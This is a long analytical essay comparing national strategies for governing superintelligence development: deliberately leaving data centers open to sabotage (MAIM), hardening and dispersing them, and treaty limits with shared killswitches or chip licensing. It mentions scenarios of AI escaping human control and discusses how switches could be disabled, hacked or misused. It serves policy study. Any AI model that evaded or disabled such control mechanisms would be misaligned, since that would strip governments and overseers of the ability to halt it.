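Hendrycks and colleagues cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent for keeping AI projects open to sabotage. They interpret the treaty in the usual way, as a choice to stay vulnerable. The AI counterpart would be "formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications" around data centers. They think fortifying a huge data center would be extremely expensive and unwise in any case, but they worry that even a rumor of it could persuade a rival that a bid for dominance had begun. An understanding would help calm that fear.

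The 1972 precedent supports this version of the idea better than it supports the reply's claim that states should stay exposed even after protection becomes practical.

The reply partly explains why states would accept this exposure. One state can impose some kinds of exposure on another, for instance by threatening to sabotage any large underground data center the other starts to build. Other kinds require the exposed state's consent. A state might keep its computing in a few places rather than scatter it because it values the stability that comes from mutual vulnerability. Exposure under threat is not evidence of a government's goodwill, but it protects the rival just as well for as long as the threat works.

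### What a state would give up

Between them, the paper, the essay and the reply would have a state forgo most of the ways to protect a frontier AI project from another major power:

- It would not bury its largest data centers, which would make them much harder to destroy with missiles.
- It would not surround them with interceptors or other active defenses. This follows from the comparison with the ABM Treaty.
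- It would keep its computing in a few large sites, even if new methods allowed it to spread the work over many small ones.
- It would let rivals know roughly how much computing power it has, where it is and what it is for, when it could have kept these things secret.
- It would protect its systems against criminals and terrorists but forgo Security Level 5 (SL5), the top level in a scale from the research organization RAND, which is meant to keep model weights safe from the most capable states.

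A state could also protect its AI projects without building anything, by threatening all-out retaliation against anyone who sabotaged them. The commenter calls this "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilizing. A ban on shelters and interceptors would do little good if a government could get the same protection by threatening potential saboteurs with nuclear weapons.

The leading state would also give up its chance of winning the AI race. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States would lose the opportunity to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. Hendrycks thinks this opportunity is mostly an illusion. Some Americans had proposed a new Manhattan Project, named after the secret atomic bomb program, in which the United States would race to superintelligence and then tell other countries what to do. He argues that nobody could keep such a project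 secret today, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data center in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared.

### Keeping sabotage limited

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes several measures to make sabotage less likely to kill people or start a wider war. One is to build large data centers far from cities. During the Cold War, planners came to favor aiming nuclear weapons at military bases rather than cities, a principle known as city avoidance. Hendrycks applies the same principle to power supplies. If the plant that runs a data center also serves a city, an attacker who disables it will also cut power to people's homes.

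Remote sites should also make the threat of sabotage more believable. In the earlier example, with its invented numbers, the rival would lose 80 from a bid for dominance and 20 from attacking, so it would attack whenever the chance of success was above 0.25. Suppose the data center is next to a city and the rival expects a much harsher response, which raises its loss from attacking to 60. It then attacks only if the chance of success is above 0.75. At 0.7, the leader can bid without interference, even though its project is highly exposed. Moving the data center to the desert brings the loss back to 20, and the leader again does better by holding back.

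For the same reason, the paper recommends that governments improve their means of cyber sabotage, so that they don't have to choose between missiles and doing nothing. This part of the proposal is uncomfortable, because both sides would be preparing attacks on each other in the name of stability.

Inspections are meant to prevent mistaken attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to demand them, so that a government doesn't have to judge a rival's project from espionage alone. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. (The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.) Inspectors inside a data center might steal trade secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having AI systems examine the code on site and report only whether the facility is keeping to agreed limits, though they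 admit this is speculative. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention checks on the location of chips, and consider early work on such methods promising.

Inspectors could also help states distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services. The same kinds of chips can be used to serve customers or run an automated research loop, and a rival that can't tell which is happening may attack both. If a government could show that a site only serves ordinary users, the rival would have no reason to disable it. Proponents hope this would protect most of the AI economy and confine the standoff to a few projects.

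All of these measures depend on governments weighing consequences and wanting to survive. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore pair deterrence with controls on AI chips, to keep the chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes that might not respond to threats.

### Preemption and the question of who attacked

Under nuclear deterrence, a country that is attacked has to know who attacked it and still have weapons to strike back. Wildeford and Delaney apply similar tests to MAIM. They doubt that victims could always identify an AI-enabled attacker or count on being able to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under MAIM, a state disables a rival's AI project before it succeeds rather than retaliating afterward. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. The state doesn't need a second-strike force, because it acts before its rival has superintelligence to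 strike with.

They consider attribution unnecessary for a related reason. A government that wants revenge has to know whom to punish, but a saboteur only has to know which project to stop. The threat of sabotage is mainly deterrence by denial, since the leader worries that its bid will fail, and it loses just as much whether the saboteurs were Chinese, Russian or never found.

The terminology is inconsistent. The original paper uses "preventive sabotage" in its abstract and "retaliatory response" in its conclusion, while the later essay refers to preemption. Strategists usually reserve "preemption" for a strike against an imminent attack. Such a strike is much easier to justify as self-defense than a preventive one.

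Hendrycks and Khoja present sabotage as defensive by treating the bid for dominance as the aggression. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja apply that description to the state seeking total power. Their argument is fairly persuasive when a project is close to success and its purpose is plain, but it is harder to accept when outsiders cannot tell whether the project is a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial effort.

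Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a state would lose its program whether it stopped voluntarily or was attacked, so it may as well continue. But the essay ties the most severe threats to especially dangerous methods, above all the automated research loop. A state that avoids those methods can keep the rest of its AI industry, so it loses much less by holding back than by being sabotaged.

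The essay argues that even a government determined to bid for AI dominance would be worse off under MAIM. It would have to divert resources from research to protection. If it ignored its rivals' warnings and kept fortifying its sites, those rivals would also see its intentions more clearly and have a better justification for stronger action.

The two authors' broadest defense is that most of the dangers critics attribute to MAIM come from the race to superintelligence itself. Frightened governments may attack too early or on bad information even if no one has proposed a doctrine. Russia, with its weak AI industry, might even prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On this view, governments can only choose between improvised sabotage and sabotage within understood limits. This argument assumes that governments would attack AI projects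 anyway. If they would not, the doctrine could create some of the danger it was supposed to contain by leading them to prepare for sabotage.

### A bridge to verified agreements

Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect the standoff to last as long as nuclear deterrence has. They hope it will delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that each can verify. Hendrycks told Frazier that countries might accept a project with clear sharing of benefits or some form of multilateral control, though only much later. Until then, they could keep competing in robotics, chips and drones. He looks to governments to restrain each other because he thinks AI companies are under too much competitive pressure to slow down voluntarily.

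The essay gives two reasons for starting with deterrence. First, wary governments are unlikely to agree to halt development unless they can detect and stop violations, and the means of sabotage would let them stop violations. Second, governments have little incentive to build inspection systems while nothing forces them to, but a government that fears an attack on its data centers has a reason to let inspectors in.

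As inspection improved, states could agree on more precise limits than they could enforce through spying and vague threats. Inspection would also replace some espionage. But Hendrycks and Khoja would keep the threat of disabling any project that broke the rules, so projects would have to stay open to attack even after states signed an agreement.

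## The case for hardening and dispersing AI infrastructure

Supporters of hardening draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. They think peace is safest when AI projects, and the societies around them, can survive an attack, because a rival then gains little by launching one. Three RAND researchers, Michael Mazarr, Karl Mueller and David Frelinger, have done much of the detailed work. They disagree with MAIM's supporters partly about nuclear history and partly about how suddenly AI could upset the balance of power.

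### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr doubts that any government will face a single moment when it must stop a rival or submit. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, with large gains in some fields and modest ones in others. Even brilliant AI systems would need time to change the military balance, since someone has to test their discoveries and manufacture what they design. He also expects a growing number of smaller emergencies. For example, a terrorist might use AI to make a new pathogen, or a system might escape human control and cause damage. Few of these dangers would come from another great power, so threatening China's data centers would do little to prevent them.

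Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements. It starts with the opposite of MAIM, a formal pledge by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would make this official doctrine and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. The two governments might also work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists making biological weapons. Mazarr concedes that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The pledge has its own commitment problem, because a state's promise not to attack is hardest to believe when its rival seems about to pull far ahead.

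The next element is intelligence. The United States would learn as much as it could about AI programs in China and elsewhere, watch for misuse and loss of control, and get better at tracing attacks to their source. Mazarr expects this intelligence to eventually matter more than intelligence about foreign militaries.

He also wants the United States to keep investing in AI and its deployment so that it never falls decisively behind. A country that is keeping up has less reason to do something desperate. But this works for both countries only while they stay fairly close, and nothing in the strategy would stop the United States from opening a lead that frightened China.

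Mazarr gives the most weight to the last element, resilience. A state would conceal, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, surround it with active defenses and build spare capacity, so that nobody could cripple it with a surprise attack. The rest of the program covers society as a whole and includes stronger computer security, better disaster recovery and practice at working while important systems are down. Another RAND analysis suggests that skill at handling AI accidents could itself become a national advantage. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe. A supporter of MAIM could accept most of these society-wide measures, since a power grid that recovers quickly from a cyberattack does little to help a state achieve dominance.

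The strategy depends heavily on Mazarr's forecast of gradual change. He makes a better case that AI will take time to affect military power than that AI itself will improve slowly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, supports the first claim. It argues that a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, would still have to convert it into wealth and power, and might not always succeed.

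Mazarr also thinks that neither government currently sees the race as a sprint to a decisive threshold. Kyle Chan likewise told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). By August, however, CNAS found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it did not guide Chinese developers as it does those in Silicon Valley. Mazarr says his strategy would face a harder test if leaders came to believe, rightly or wrongly, in a sudden threshold.

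### Mueller's three approaches and the AGI Rideout

Mueller offers a more general framework in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In his framework, a government considering a preventive attack compares what it expects from attacking with what it expects from leaving the rival alone. A defender can make an attack less likely to succeed, increase the attacker's expected losses, or make peace more attractive.

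Mueller calls the first approach "protect and preempt", which includes both the physical measures Mazarr recommends and attacks on the enemy's means of attack. The defender bears most of the burden in advance, through spending and slower AI progress. It also has to protect many different things, because an attacker who cannot get a missile to a data center may be able to bribe an employee. Deterrence by denial is also weaker when attacks take few resources. An army that expects to lose will usually not invade, but a hacking team can try again every week, even if each attempt is very unlikely to work.

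"Threaten and respond" relies on punishment. It may cost less than guarding everything, and the American and Chinese nuclear arsenals probably already discourage a large missile attack on either country's AI industry. Small or deniable attacks are harder to deter, because a threat of nuclear war over a damaged transformer is not believable and the victim may not know whom to punish. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter them either. A state that is losing the AI race might give up its own projects to destroy the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen.

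He also mentions that a government can make retaliation more believable by putting likely targets near civilians. Supporters of MAIM recommend remote sites instead, because they want sabotage to remain a usable threat. Where to put a data center therefore depends on whether its owner wants to discourage attacks or make them safer to carry out.

"Reassure and reward" includes shared technology, openness about AI programs and, as one possibility, deliberately leaving AI infrastructure vulnerable. Mueller accepts that vulnerability can reassure a rival, but only if the rival is confident it could inflict enough harm to deter a betrayal. He doubts that the United States could easily arrange this. Its AI industry is large, has a lot of duplication and is mostly privately owned, so the government would have to persuade or force companies to become easier targets.

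A government can combine the three approaches up to a point. Better attribution of cyberattacks helps it punish attackers and threatens nobody, and many forms of resilience add little to a state's power to attack. But Mueller writes that a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". Where the two conflict, he leans toward protection. He advises governments to reduce weaknesses that might tempt a worried rival, and he advises the leading state to stop overselling what AGI would do for its military power. He expects companies to resist costly precautions if they see no need for them.

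*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) proposes the protective approach for the United States. The name resembles the nuclear planners' phrase "ride out", which means absorbing an attack and remaining able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller would make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare countermeasures as rivals develop new military uses of AI. They present this as a way to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to leave future leaders as many options as possible. They do not aim to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

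This strategy requires less of a government than Mazarr's because it doesn't depend on China making or keeping any promise, but it also does less to ease Chinese fears. An unsigned blog critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), disputes the paper's description of the strategy as "relatively low-cost", given how much of the industry it would have to duplicate, disperse and guard. It also suggests that Beijing might see these measures as preparation for a technological monopoly.

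### City, silo or shield

Mazarr's main conceptual objection is that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War. He argues that nuclear peace depended on secure second-strike forces, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of a first strike, provoked only by a rival's progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the difference. In AI Frontiers, they describe the nuclear comparison as a teaching aid and say their argument rests on features particular to AI. This protects the proposal from the charge that it misunderstands nuclear deterrence, but it also makes nuclear history weaker evidence that leaving AI infrastructure exposed would keep the peace.

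The objection raises the question of what the hostage is. Cold War strategists who followed Schelling wanted cities exposed and retaliatory weapons protected. A data center has something in common with both, and with missile shields, which also worried those strategists.

| A data center seen as | What its destruction would take away | What the Cold War rule implies |
|---|---|---|
| A city | Wealth and services its owner values | Leave it exposed, so that its owner has something to lose |
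| A missile silo | The power to strike back | Protect it, so that nobody gains by attacking first |
| A missile shield under construction | A future ability to fight without fearing retaliation | Forbid it, or make sure a rival can stop it |

Data centers that run everyday services for banks, hospitals and offices are comparable to cities as hostages. But cities made good hostages during the Cold War partly because an attacker would have gained almost nothing by destroying them. Destroying a rival's computing sites would benefit the attacker by weakening a competitor, so a state that is behind in AI might attack even if the leading state had kept its word.

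The earlier worked example assumed that the rival gains nothing by attacking a restrained leader. Suppose instead that a rival that is losing commercially and militarily gains 30 if it wrecks the leader's project. The rival loses 20 by attacking, so with a 0.7 chance of success its expected gain is 21, which leaves it ahead by 1. A leader that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back. If hardening cuts the chance of success to 0.1, the expected gain falls to 3 and the rival does not attack. This is the example's strongest argument for hardening, though a leader that well protected can also bid for dominance safely.

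If a data center is more like a silo, it should be hardened. Suppose a country's armed forces come to depend on AI to detect attacks or defend their networks. A rival that could disable this AI might hope to escape retaliation, and the country would feel pressure to act before losing it. Leaving such systems exposed would damage crisis stability, just as parking bombers in the open does.

A project to build superintelligence is much less like a silo. Retaliation depends on submarines, missiles and the people who command them, and a country can still use them if its largest training site is destroyed. If the project might produce a working missile defense or a way to find enemy submarines, it is closer to the shield that McNamara feared, and protecting it would threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. Mazarr's appeal to guaranteed retaliation is therefore a better argument for hardening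 military AI systems than for hardening the projects that MAIM is about.

Researchers disagree about whether superintelligence could do what the shield was supposed to do. In another chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A government could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and its opponent could use decoys, move weapons at random or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon thinks new AI weapons would only add to the "condition of mutual hostages" that already exists. Delaney also expects even superintelligence to have difficulty overcoming nuclear deterrence.

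If AI does not threaten the nuclear balance, the vulnerability of each country's cities to retaliation still deters aggression, and neither country needs to leave its data centers exposed as well. Hardening them would then be fairly harmless, because the project inside could not free its owner from the fear of retaliation. If AI does threaten the balance, hardening would protect a project that could remove that fear. The case for protecting frontier projects is therefore strongest in the first case. Nobody can test in advance whether AI threatens the balance, so each government will act on what it believes.

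### Hardening in order to win

Wildeford and Delaney describe a more competitive strategy, in which the United States would harden its AI projects and make it difficult for China to learn how advanced they are or where to strike. It would also commit to massive retaliation for any sabotage. They point out that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of American nuclear policy, already allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government that believed such a threat might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

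Unlike Resilient Equilibrium, this approach keeps open what they call "the option of decisive US victory". They do not endorse it and call it risky, but they add that it "isn't obviously riskier" than practicing MAIM without clear red lines or an agreed escalation ladder.

The shelters and hidden sites of a country planning to win would look much the same from a satellite as those of a country that only wanted to survive an attack. Mazarr relies on pledges and reassurance to make the difference clear, but a government planning to win would have good reason to make the same pledges. The competitive strategy is meant to leave China with no good way to act on its distrust, but it does nothing to make American restraint believable.

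### What governments and companies are doing

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centers for military and intelligence use that could withstand attack by the most capable foreign states. It asked defense and intelligence agencies to write technical standards for these centers with industry. That December, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop physical and digital security requirements for its AI suppliers. The Golden Dome missile defense, if it worked, would protect data centers along with the rest of the country. Washington has begun to protect the AI its armed forces would rely on, but companies still make most decisions about commercial training sites.

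Those companies have concentrated on preventing theft. In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic adopted stricter protections for its model weights but said they were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Dispersal is happening mostly for commercial reasons. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia to work on the same training run, largely because it is hard to find enough land and power in one place. American companies are also building abroad, which could provide the redundancy among allies that Mueller recommends but also gives adversaries more places to strike. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may attract more attention from adversaries as AI infrastructure expands.

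China has spread out its computing too. Since 2022 its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program has steered data centers toward eight regional hubs, including several in the interior, where land and electricity are cheaper. In Guizhou the technology company Tencent keeps servers in tunnels dug into a hill. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* describes a $295 billion Chinese spending plan for AI infrastructure in 2026. The plan is to build more computing capacity, and its size is little indication of how well China will protect that capacity.

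A pledge not to attack is further away. After discussing AI in Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese leaders told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. But CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and also prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Planners rehearse many operations they never carry out, so holding an exercise would not mean the United States had decided to attack. Still, the exercise would fit oddly with Mazarr's proposed doctrine, and Chinese officials who read the recommendation would have another reason to want shelters.

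### The reply from supporters of exposure

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote their essay before Mazarr published his proposal, but their points about the cost of hardening and the hostile signal it sends still apply to much of it. They also write in AI Frontiers that "an opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence" would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation.

The argument about cost is weaker for a government than for a company, because a government can require all of its companies to take the same precautions, or pay for them itself. But the government would still worry about falling behind foreign rivals, and Mazarr's own strategy makes keeping pace with them essential.

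Their warning about opacity applies to Resilient Equilibrium, in which Mazarr wants each side to feel confident about its knowledge of the other's progress but also lists hiding and concealment among the ways to protect AI infrastructure. If both countries hide their infrastructure, each will find it harder to learn what the other is doing. A government could avoid much of this problem by relying on dispersal and spare capacity at sites it openly declares. Its rival could then count the sites and see roughly what they were for, even if it could not destroy them all.

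Mueller argues that most measures that protect an AI industry provide little offensive power, so they should alarm a rival less than new missiles would. This partly answers the concern that hardening signals hostility. It is convincing for backup generators and background checks, but less so for a bunker around an automated research loop, because the rival fears what the protected project will produce.

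When a state starts hardening may matter more than any of these considerations. In the earlier example, the rival attacked while the leader was digging shelters because the rival expected to lose 80 from the bid for dominance that would follow. Suppose the digging starts while the rival still thinks it could lose only 20 to the leader's AI. If it attacked, it would lose 20 immediately and still face a 30% chance of losing the 20 from the AI, for an expected loss of 26. It would lose 20 by waiting, so it waits. A state may therefore get through construction safely if it hardens its projects before anyone fears them. If it begins when superintelligence seems close, its rival has the strongest reason to strike before the shelters are finished.

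## The case for agreed limits and shared off-switches

Under both exposure and hardening, states go on building more powerful AI without settling who could stop whom. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, want governments to agree on limits before dangerous systems exist, and to check openly that the limits are kept. They expect a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to escape human control, so they think it matters little which country builds it.

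They accept that force may be necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries agreeing to stop frontier development should be willing to bomb a rogue data center. They object to MAIM because its threats come too late and depend on things a foreign government can't see.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis makes this argument in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He draws partly on Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence to list seven conditions for a successful threat, then compares MAIM with them.

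| Condition | Abecassis's view of MAIM |
|---|---|
| The rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because ordinary AI progress leads toward the same abilities |
| The threatening state can tell when the rival crosses the line | Not met, because the signs are hard to read even for developers |
| The threatening state can explain clearly where the line is | Not met, because progress is gradual and the line is vague |
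| It is believably able to carry out the threat | Doubtful, because sabotage would probably only delay a project |
| It is believably willing to do so | Uncertain for open attacks, though smaller steps first might show resolve |
| The threatened harm outweighs the gain | Doubtful, because a delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, because leaders might become cautious or panic |

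Abecassis sees red lines as the main problem. Hendrycks has offered the automated research loop as an example of a red line, and expects such a loop to take months. Abecassis thinks a state that waited for one would be reacting about as late as it could. There may be very little time between an acceptable use, such as AI that writes software by itself, and a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. The loop also has no obvious starting point. If each new model speeds up AI researchers a little more, a rival can approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack.

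Drawing the line earlier, at the skills that make a loop possible, doesn't help much. A company that trains a model to program better also makes it better at AI research, whether or not the company means to. The company's engineers can't predict how good the model will be, and later training or new software tools can add abilities after testing.

Abecassis also finds MAIM's plan for inspections circular. States would demand inspections by threatening sabotage, but that threat requires a red line they can monitor, and they can't monitor MAIM's red line without inspections. A state could instead threaten something else its rival values, such as ordinary industry, but Abecassis considers that close to blackmail and would want to scrutinize any openness gained that way.

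He proposes instead drawing the line at the manufacture of advanced chips, or at the concentration of computing power in data centers large enough for frontier development. These are much easier to observe than the abilities of an unfinished model, and they come earlier, so other states have longer to respond. But states would have to forgo advanced AI altogether for a time, including some of its benefits.

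An earlier limit is easier to monitor but probably harder to enforce. Abecassis asks why states aren't already threatening each other over AI, beyond export controls. One likely reason is that a chip factory doesn't frighten anyone enough to risk a war. A government that threatened to bomb one would struggle to meet his fifth condition, believable willingness, unless both sides had agreed beforehand that the limit mattered.

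### Making a secret dash take longer

Two of his colleagues, Barnett and Scher (2025), write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that mutual sabotage "may be a default" if sabotage is easy enough, and they ask what would make it safer. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They rate both risks as low in the future they prefer, in which countries build the means to halt dangerous AI and eventually use them. These ratings are judgments rather than calculations, and the low ones assume that governments have already reached an agreement, which is the hardest part.

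Barnett and Scher think stability depends on breakout time, which is how long a state needs to advance secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Rivals have to notice and respond within that time, which is easier if they improve their monitoring or if every state starts further from dangerous AI. Countries could therefore dismantle data centers and chip plants, much as the signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty scrapped warships. They could also agree early not to put data centers in bunkers or on submarines, which would make staying vulnerable a legal duty.

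Dismantling buildings may not prevent a breakout if AI systems that can automate AI research already exist, because a small number of chips might be enough for one. Countries would then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, and Barnett and Scher expect that countries would find this difficult to prove.

### The draft agreement

In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published the full text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China and ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

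The rules on chips cover any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to gather all such clusters into declared, monitored sites. Large data centers could stay where they are under their current owners, but smaller clusters might have to move. Countries couldn't use more sites than inspectors could watch, and the coalition's technical body could order them to consolidate further. The cutoff is 16 because that many H100s, running well, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

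Gathering chips together makes them easier to disable as well as to count, and the draft's commentary gives this as a reason for doing it. The treaty would require the concentration that supporters of hardening want to avoid. It would also permit sabotage. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes. Other members would promise not to retaliate against such actions if they were measured.

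The draft is weakest where the United States and China suspect each other. The executive council must reach consensus to inspect a suspected secret site, and its only initial members are those two countries. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own soil or a ruling that it had broken the agreement. Protective Actions need no advance approval, so the last safeguard between the two countries would still be one government's decision to attack.

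Limits on computing power also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² four years later, barely enough to require approval. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, which may be harder to police than data centers. It also focuses on training because existing models did not seem able to do much AI research themselves in August 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, and controlling how people use finished models would require more intrusive monitoring.

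A country could leave on twelve months' notice, twice what the ABM Treaty required, but it would first have to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters. A government determined to race would seem to have little reason to comply. The draft's commentary mentions North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### Who holds the switch

A joint off-switch would let other states stop a project without attacking it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the idea only in a parenthesis, as a multilateral form of sabotage. Barnett and Scher ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like.

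The commentary on the draft agreement describes several options, though the treaty text doesn't require any of them. American and Chinese officials could install killswitches that let either country permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. Manufacturers could instead build chips with locks that need regular approval from several governments, so that a project continues only while both rivals consent. Countries could also move important computing sites to third countries, which would seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement. Or a neutral agency could hold a remote switch.

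Each design can fail through misuse, tampering or hacking:

| Design | Misuse | The owner disables it | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either state can halt either project | A rival stops an honest project, or demands concessions for leaving it alone | The project keeps running, and the rival has only sabotage left | An intruder could shut down both countries' projects |
| Both states must consent for a project to continue | A rival refuses to renew an honest project's license | Removing the lock frees the chips, but cutting the connection stops them when the license expires | Forged approvals keep a banned project running, or blocked ones stop a legal project |
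| A third party holds the switch | One side bribes or bullies the holder into stopping the other, or into doing nothing | A remote switch fails like a killswitch, but if the chips are abroad the owner has to recover them by force | An intruder could trigger a remote switch or block it, while guards at a foreign site could still cut the power by hand |

A killswitch shuts down a project's chips when it receives a signal, while a licensing system shuts them down when approvals stop arriving. The difference matters most in a crisis, when a government planning a bid for dominance might cut its links with the outside world. A killswitch signal might then fail to reach its chips, but they would still stop once their licenses expired, without anyone having to act. Licensing would also stop an honest country's chips if a software fault or a damaged cable interrupted the approvals. Shorter licenses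 would stop a cheating country sooner but make these accidental shutdowns more likely.

A third party is useful only if it can act against the owner's wishes. The draft treaty allows for remote controls that would let the executive council disable chips, but the council decides by consensus. The United States and China could each veto a shutdown of their own projects, so the switch would work mainly against everyone else.

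A rival would lose little by using a switch, which makes the threat more believable but also makes abuse more tempting. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, the rival lost 20 by attacking. Suppose it loses only 2 by using a switch, and the switch works 95% of the time. A leader can then expect −14 from bidding for dominance, compared with 40 from restraint, so it holds back. But a rival that would gain 30 by wrecking even a restrained leader's project could expect a net gain of 26.5 from using the switch, compared with 1 from sabotage that worked 70% of the time. The leader could retaliate by halting the rival's project, but that is a weak deterrent if the project is small. A halt that lasted only until inspectors had visited would reduce the temptation more reliably than the permanent shutdown in the draft's commentary.

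At least one company already has a fast switch of its own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central system that tracks models running on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job, and output also stops if the system itself goes down. Speed is unlikely, then, to be the obstacle to a joint switch. But OpenAI alone controls this one, and a Chinese official could not use it or confirm that it covered every chip. Scher and colleagues think chip-level controls secure enough for rival states probably need another two to five years of development.

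A working joint switch would be far more precise than attacking a data center with missiles or malware. It could stop one training run without killing anyone or interrupting the hospitals and banks that use the same building. But unlike sabotage, a switch requires the target's consent, through a treaty, along with inspectors to check that the owner hasn't bypassed it and enough trust for each government to let the other's equipment into its most valuable computers. It also wouldn't affect chips that a country has hidden. A cautious government would probably keep its plans for sabotage even after the switches were in place.

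### Whether states would agree without a threat

MAIM's proponents doubt that governments would accept such terms unless they feared something worse. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, dismisses a voluntary moratorium partly because militaries want the abilities that would trigger the pause, such as hacking. It predicts that states will break their treaties without the threat of force. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fear of sabotage to make governments accept inspections. They argue in AI Frontiers that those inspections could then support earlier red lines of the kind Abecassis wants.

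They also reject his demand for clear lines. They write that, in most projections, an automated research loop would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They point out that the American threat to answer severe cyberattacks with nuclear weapons has no precise threshold either, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. This example supports them less than it seems to, because a national blackout is obvious as soon as it happens, while Abecassis worries that a foreign government might not notice a research loop in time.

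The ABM Treaty is evidence that states can reach an agreement without a threat of force. Neither superpower secured it by threatening to bomb the other's radars, and both had reason to avoid an expensive race in defenses that barely worked. Halting AI would require rival states to give up something much more useful, so fear of sabotage may be more necessary this time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a halt doesn't exist yet, and propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. They are counting on leaders to become frightened of superintelligence itself, even if their own country builds it.

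## Whether AI projects can be kept stoppable, and how a rival would check

Whether governments rely on a standoff or on a treaty, they need some way to stop a project that breaks the rules. In the earlier worked example, the leader held back only when an attack had a better than one-half chance of stopping a bid for dominance. Nobody knows the real chance. The evidence comes from the Stuxnet worm, role-playing exercises, tests on simulated networks and, since March 2026, strikes on working data centers in the Persian Gulf.

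### Stopping a project or only delaying it

The best argument that sabotage could stop an AI project is that its hardware is concentrated and hard to replace. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes the AI chip supply chain as concentrated and often brittle in his arms control essay *Proving the Negative* (2026). An owner that loses its chips may have to wait behind other buyers for new ones.

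David Abecassis of MIRI thinks sabotage would usually cause only a delay. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering before the run ended and could restart from the last good saved copy. If engineers save a copy every day and take a week to notice the damage, they lose about eight days of work plus repair time. To do more harm, a saboteur has to stay hidden for months or keep coming back.

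Destroying hardware does more lasting damage, but destroying enough of it is difficult. Even Stuxnet, which Abecassis counts as a success, probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips come in different designs and belong to different companies, so malware that ruins some of them may not work on others. Operators could also turn the machines off before the malware spread.

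If the work of a training run divides evenly among its chips, losing a fraction f of them makes the remaining work take 1/(1 − f) times as long. Losing 11% would turn 100 remaining days into 112. Losing half would double the time, and losing 90% would multiply it by ten. An attacker therefore gets a long delay only by destroying most of the chips, and only if the owner can't quickly replace them.

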